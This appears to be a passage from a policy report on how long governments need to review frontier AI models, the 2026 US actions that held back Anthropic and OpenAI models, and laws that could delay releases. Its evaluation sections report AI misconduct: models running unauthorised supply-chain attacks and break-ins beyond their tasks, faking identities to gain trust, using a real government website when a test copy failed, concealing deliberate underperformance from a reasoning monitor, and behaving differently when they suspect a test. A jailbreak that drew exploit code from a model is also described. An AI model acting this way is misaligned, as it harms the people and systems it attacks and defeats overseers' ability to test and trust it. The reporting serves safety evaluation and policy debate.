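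The US government's 30-day review window is long enough for one complete round, with five days to spare, but not for a second. If the repaired safeguards fail, repairing and attacking them again would take 12 days and end on day 34. The window is also too short for retraining. A month is therefore more useful for addressing misuse than misalignment, because a developer can often deal with misuse by strengthening the safeguards around a model. Misalignment is a fault in the model itself, and correcting it will usually require more training unless the developer is willing to rely on monitoring.

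A 90-day window has room for two rounds of retraining and testing, with the second ending on day 84, assuming retraining takes three weeks. If retraining took 60 days, even the first repeat of the tests would run past the deadline. The in-depth study of behaviour would end on day 87, too late to fix whatever it found. Three months is long enough to understand one serious fault, or to correct faults that the testers already understand, but probably not both.

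### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's work on Astra illustrates what a short evaluation can find. After the summer's incidents, AISI built a new test of whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

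AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a fully simulated test run before the model's public release. Other language models produced the response to each of Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to see what Astra would attempt without them.

GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) describes how Astra created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. Astra sometimes made honest contributions first to win the developers' trust.

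The rate depends heavily on the instructions. In results OpenAI published with the model, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. None of these percentages estimates how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Astra's reasoning addressed the limits of the task in every run where AISI checked for this. It often asked for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

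OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. When the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI sampled everyday work while AISI chose situations in which breaking the rules was an easy way to succeed. OpenAI's figure is probably more useful to someone who wants help with a website, while AISI's is more useful to someone who plans to have Astra work unsupervised on a hard security problem.

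A longer review window might not have changed the outcome. OpenAI had AISI's main findings before the launch and included them in the system card. It still released the model because its alignment tests as a whole gave it enough confidence to do so. AISI's full report followed 25 days later.

### What more time does not cure

AISI's simulations also have a weakness that extra weeks would not fix. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. Its attacks there are much less worrying if it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt.

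Models recognise tests more and more often. In 41% of cases in Apollo's runs at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra said that it was being evaluated, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra said so in 51% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Repeating a test that the model recognises measures more precisely how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested, which is not what the testers want to know.

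To find out whether this awareness affects what its models do, Anthropic's investigators looked at signals inside Mythos 5.2. They linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell how far to adjust the other results. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

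A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines a good result much more than a bad one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

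A model could also hide its abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, although it had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. There is no evidence that Astra sandbags without instructions, but such evidence would be hard to find.

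Even an honest result goes out of date. OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. Users will keep trying these things for as long as the model is available. Testers also improve their tests. On 1 December, 89 days after Astra's launch, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI calls it the hardest network it has built so far. This test did not yet exist in August, so no review then could have included it.

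The last problem is that nobody has agreed what counts as passing. OpenAI has four tests for its most serious level of biological risk, and says it was difficult to set a threshold for three of them. It settled on provisional thresholds after internal discussions, drawing partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. There is even less guidance on misaligned behaviour. No law or common standard sets the rate that should keep a model off the market, so there is no agreed way to judge whether Astra's 29.2%, or even 2 in 500, is too high. With another month AISI could have measured the rate more precisely, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model.

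### When access or more testers would help more

More time helps only if time was what the testers lacked. Apollo could not compare Astra's rate of test awareness with that of its predecessor, Sol, because Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought. AISI had planned to monitor Astra using summaries of its reasoning, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. Another month with the same access would not have fixed either problem. Similarly, outsiders could repeat Anthropic's work on test awareness only with access to the model's internal signals.

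For rare behaviour, the number of runs matters more than the number of days. Inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Even at one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Those runs could take a day or a month, depending mainly on how many requests the developer lets the tester send at once and who pays for the computing power.

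The search for jailbreaks can speed up in the same way. OpenAI used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on one part of its automated search. A thousand chips could do that in a little over eight days, and ten thousand in less than a day. An outside tester with a few dozen chips would need most of a year.

More testers help because they look in different places. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models, described in July, missed a group of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Time alone had not exposed the January break-in, which went unnoticed for seven months until Anthropic prepared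 to show its records to an outsider.

Outside testers need some independence for this to work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization takes no payment for its assessments, but it relies on developers for access and free use of their models. OpenAI also had to approve the text of METR's GPT-5 report. A legal right to test and publish would remove that dependence. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants the law to require, could start during training and skip most of the first step.

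Extra people and better access do little to speed up steps that must happen in order. Ten teams may find a jailbreak sooner than one, but all ten then have to wait for the developer to fix it. Laboratory studies and preparing new tests also take time that more computing power can't replace. If developers gave testers good access from the start, a 30-day window could go mostly to fixes and retesting, which testers have most often had to leave out.

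## What happened when the US government held models back in 2026?

The US government's 30-day review window comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. By the end of June, his administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to restrict the launch of one of its models. It took neither action under the order, whose review process did not exist yet.

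### The order and its May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but dropped it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to selected partners, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that little else changed. The shorter window leaves no time to retrain a faulty model.

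*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed text printed in the Federal Register, sorts models only by their ability to hack. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for testing that ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting White House and cybersecurity officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still under development.

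If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen the security of essential services. The order doesn't say how long this partner stage lasts, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

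Every step is voluntary, although Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Both the draft and the signed order explicitly rule out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing, and the signed order contains no penalty for refusing. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warned that companies that stay out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

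The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could fail if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the window is too short to find the risks. The order also does not define a covered frontier model or provide new money, and it has no procedure for what happens if the testers find something dangerous. Officials could warn the developer, but they would need some other power to stop the release.

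### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used another power ten days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a directive that put both models under export controls, which limit the technology that can go to foreign countries and foreign citizens. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

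Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

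Officials cited national security, but Anthropic says they gave no details in their letter. The concern came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding. In the company's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown denied attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its comparison covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that someone would find a broader technique.

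Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Lack of testing time therefore does not explain the dispute. Nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone, because no developer can prevent all such jailbreaks.

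Anthropic made a small repair, working with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown seems hard to justify.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credits a single safety filter with ending the standoff.

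Anthropic also made promises that may matter more than the filter. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also lend the testers technical staff and computing power. The order was meant to arrange much of this by voluntary agreement, but the government got it from Anthropic just after taking the company's best product offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

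### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, although no directive required it to.

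A source told Axios that the government held GPT-5.6 back because of its "Mythos-like" capability. The administration wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate while it was still building its testing framework. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. So the concern was GPT-5.6's general ability, whereas with Fable 5 officials could at least point to a particular jailbreak.

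OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview. Altman publicly called this "bad news" and told his staff it was not the company's preferred long-term approach. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Axios as reporting on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. That puts the delay at 12 days or slightly more.

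It isn't clear who made the final decision on the partners. Axios wrote that the government would approve them, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were taking part. It is also unclear what the delay achieved. Officials had seen what the model could do before the preview began, and the published accounts mention no fault that OpenAI fixed during the delay.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that OpenAI's consent was hardly voluntary, since it had watched the government shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier. But Axios' source says OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic directive, so fear can't be the whole explanation. Still, having just seen what might follow a refusal, OpenAI had less reason to test whether the request was really optional.

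| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at launch |
| Legal basis | Export controls | None; a White House request |
| Stated reason | National security; a reported jailbreak | Hacking ability like that of Mythos |
| Known repair | A new classifier | None |
| End | Controls lifted on 30 June | Clearance reported on 8 July |
| Time lost | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days for the first users of Mythos 5 | At least 12 days for the public |

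Both delays were about misuse. But Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked real targets in AISI's July exercise without being jailbroken by a user, although some of the developers' safeguards were off. A better filter for dangerous requests would not have addressed the models' tendency to go beyond their task.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it, or when companies would start using it. Some details leaked after officials met the big technology companies on 4 August, including a planned exemption for lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption spares small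 developers a burden, but a low-cost model can still be good at hacking, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, which makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. Publishing the threshold could also show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous. But the order does not require secrecy for the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies, how officials choose partners, or what happens on day 31. The White House could publish those rules without revealing any of the tests.

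It had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. The last point matters to AISI, whose tests depend on early access to American models. The framework still seems to be unpublished, and without the text outsiders can't tell whether a given release followed it.

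### The task force since October

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

The task force's first case was an incident that Anthropic disclosed. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the response. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing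 a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were concentrating on what existing law allows. In November they urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

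The first deadlines were set on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the task force and company leaders had agreed dates for four goals of the nonbinding accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Auditors and incident reports may well help the government learn about problems inside the companies that it would have missed in June, but they don't give it a review window or the power to hold a model.

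### Objections and the defence

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. The worry about development seems overstated for delays of 12 and 19 days. The two American developers lost sales, but the limits on public access did not stop their engineers from working on the next model.

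The worry about foreign sales is stronger. The directive singled out foreigners, and it took effect on a Friday evening without warning. A European bank that had built its software around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight. The bank would now have a good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, where the US government couldn't switch it off.

People on both the left and the right have criticized the administration's methods. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had set up an involuntary licensing regime. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding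 which models to approve, as quoted by PYMNTS.

The Center for American Progress describes how a president could abuse such a system. He could secretly choose one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. That dispute gave outsiders good reason to want the evidence for the June directive, though it doesn't show that the directive was a punishment. Officials had not included the evidence even in their letter to Anthropic.

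The think tank goes too far when it calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of the order. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and it leaves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, in place. The administration kept to the wording of its promise, and a developer that had read the order as a guarantee against forced delays was wrong.

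The third complaint is about competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), an article in the Dutch technology outlet The Next Web, reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the previews. Large companies could plan their releases around rules that smaller ones had never seen. The reported exemption reduces this disadvantage for developers of cheap open models. But a startup can't rely on the exemption without knowing which models it covers, and it will most need to know this as its models approach the frontier.

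The best defence of the administration is that it had to act before any proper system existed. Anthropic had shown in April what a model of this class could do to other people's software, and by late June two companies had such models ready for wide use. Congress had passed no law for the purpose, and the framework was still weeks from completion. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The delays were short, and both companies got their products back on the market. This is a decent argument for stepping in during June, but it doesn't justify withholding the rules in December.

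### How fast a government can act without a new law

The directive took Fable 5 offline the day it arrived, three days after launch. The government got a staged release of GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. So a government can obtain a delay within hours if an existing power happens to apply, and almost as fast if the company prefers not to refuse.

Such a delay has a weak legal foundation. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the June episode did not settle how far the government can use export controls for this purpose. The controls amounted to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. If developers learn to check nationality, the next directive of this kind would leave a model available to more than 300 million Americans, including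 criminals. Such a directive would also do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Above all, the government lacked a written standard for which findings would require a model to be withdrawn and which fixes would allow its return, so the length of each delay depended on negotiation. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by four things: how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. That scale would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, but not with GPT-5.6, because officials were worried about that model's ability rather than a particular jailbreak.

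The government also lacked experts. Khan said it had not hired the ones it needed or done any preparatory work, because some officials had dismissed the risks. CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work under the order, and with what resources.

Unlike a review window before release, the directive restricted work inside a developer. But it did so by nationality, barring Anthropic's foreign researchers, including any working on safety, from the models while their American colleagues could legally continue working with them.

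## Which laws and court cases could make a developer wait?

In June the US government used export controls to take two models offline, because Congress had not given it a power designed for the purpose. Legislators have written many AI bills since then, and some are already law. But most of these laws only require developers to write, publish or report something, so a company can comply in full and still release a dangerous model on schedule.

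The European Union's AI Act is an exception because it includes a power to have a model taken off the market. In the United States, the clearest power of this kind is in a House bill that will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in immediate danger. No official has to approve the framework or the report before the model is released.

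The law comes closest to imposing a delay by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they write. If a developer promised in its framework to hold a model until certain safeguards were ready, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for an early release. But the developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could remove the promise and release the model before explaining the change.

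In 2024 California considered a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) describes as a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. That may well be true of what companies disclose, but the legislature left out a power to hold back models, and officials can't add one.

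New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to more closely match California's law, and the amendments removed this ban. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, much less time than California allows, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

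Even the original prohibition would not have set aside time for review before a release. The developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have challenged that decision only by suing. But the prohibition would have given the attorney general a legal ground to ask a judge to stop a release. The amended law provides no such ground.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state does. An annual audit can show that a company broke its own rules, but perhaps months after it released the model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

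After the summer's break-ins, the legislators behind these laws publicly asked the companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). Their appeal suggests they know the laws cannot force a slowdown.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

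The Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation. Under Article 93 it can then request that a developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

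The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and it does not seem to have publicly restricted or recalled a model yet. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere came to light just before the powers took effect. In future, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on the developer to report a problem.

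The act does not require the Commission's approval before release, and it sets no minimum number of days for testing. Under a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They make that judgement themselves, at least until the Commission challenges it.

The act's territorial reach is a bigger limitation. A recall would remove a model from the European market, but the developer could keep selling it in the United States and using it in research. The act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have stopped OpenAI from running the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Europeans might get more time before they are exposed to a product, but AI development could continue at the same speed.

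### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no law designed to let ministers hold back a frontier model. AISI tests models by agreement with developers, and it can publish a worrying result but can't block a release.

China has had a stronger check on public release since August 2023. Under its interim rules for generative AI, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, so officials can delay a chatbot's launch. But much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, and the rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore use a powerful model to build its successor while waiting for permission to launch.

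### An emergency brake in the House

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the most detailed power to stop a model. They published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June and turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July.

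Most of the bill resembles the state laws. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifiers would have access to staff and unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks. If they recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe its response. A negative report would not by itself stop the company from releasing or using a model.

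Section 8 is much stronger and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

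An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding with evidence.
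4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.

A developer could therefore have to wait up to 135 days before the Secretary needed a second finding. No court could review the order until it became final, except for constitutional claims. A mistaken provisional order could use up half of a three-month lead before a judge looked at the evidence.

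The bill would give developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would solve the problem. Once the developer met those conditions, the Secretary would have to lift the order. An order's restrictions would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape them by renaming its product. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

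The same section would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If that risk was the real reason for the directive against Fable 5, the bill would have made the directive unenforceable. But officials who feared a smaller or less immediate danger could still use export controls, so the government might, oddly, have more freedom to improvise when its case for a restriction was weaker.

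Section 8 covers development and internal use, so it could in principle have applied to the model that broke into Hugging Face. It's less clear that officials could have met the threshold, because the break-in caused far less than a billion dollars in damage and they would have had to show that something much worse was impending.

They would also have needed to know about the danger in time. Developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and verifiers would have the same deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. But the bill doesn't give the government a fixed period to examine each model before release.

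### The Senate bills

Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require developers to give the government access to a model at least 45 days before release. On the schedule set out earlier, 45 days would be enough for a full round of tests and a second repair of the safeguards, but not for retraining the model and repeating the tests.

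On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Because the Senate never voted, the episode doesn't show how much support the bill has.

Warner had introduced a milder version in July. It would have required developers to give the NSA a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill text published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk, or that someone could modify to do so. Like OpenAI's request to Congress, the bill selects models by what they can do, not by the computing power used to train them.

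The July bill set a minimum fine of $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, or $36.5 million for a year. A company with billions in revenue could treat that as a fee for launching early. But the fine could be higher, and a company might care more about its government contracts.

Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a draft bill that would let the government directly block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Companies would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the tests, and they had published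 no text.

By the end of September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the elections, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

Senator Josh Hawley had proposed compulsory testing a year earlier. His bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a programme to test the most powerful systems, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum.

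Senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill concerns shutting down a system that is already running. That could limit the damage after a failure, but it would not give testers any time before a release.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Power to stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, model reports and incident reports | None | In force |
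| New York's RAISE Act | Framework and incident reports | None; amendment removed the bar on risky releases | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Framework and incident reports; yearly audits from 2028 | None | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Power in force since 2 August 2026 |
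| FRONTIER Act | Model reports, audits and licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, use or release | Not passed |
| Warner's September bill | Government access at least 45 days before release | A review window, not a hold | Blocked on 29 September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Duty of care and testing | Government can block release | Talks stalled in September |
| Hawley's bill | Testing by the Department of Energy | Fines for avoiding the programme | Not passed |

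### Should federal law override the states?

Both the House bill and the Senate draft would preempt, or override, some state laws. Representative Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". Developers have a reasonable complaint about having to report the same incident to several states under different deadlines.

Opponents worry that Congress will remove state protections and put little in their place. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He said the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding government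 standards that states could add to. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported opposition to the draft from industry, as well as from civil society and labour groups.

Preemption could stop a state from creating a waiting period, but it would not remove an existing one, because none of the three state laws contains one. The June draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years. A state law requiring developers to wait for research would almost certainly be one of those laws.

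The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no end date. It would override state rules for developers on outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Its section on audits also covers any requirement to obtain approval before training or releasing a model, so a state could not set up its own licensing system. A court would have to decide whether a state could still make every developer wait 60 days, which might be allowed because nobody would have to audit or approve anything.

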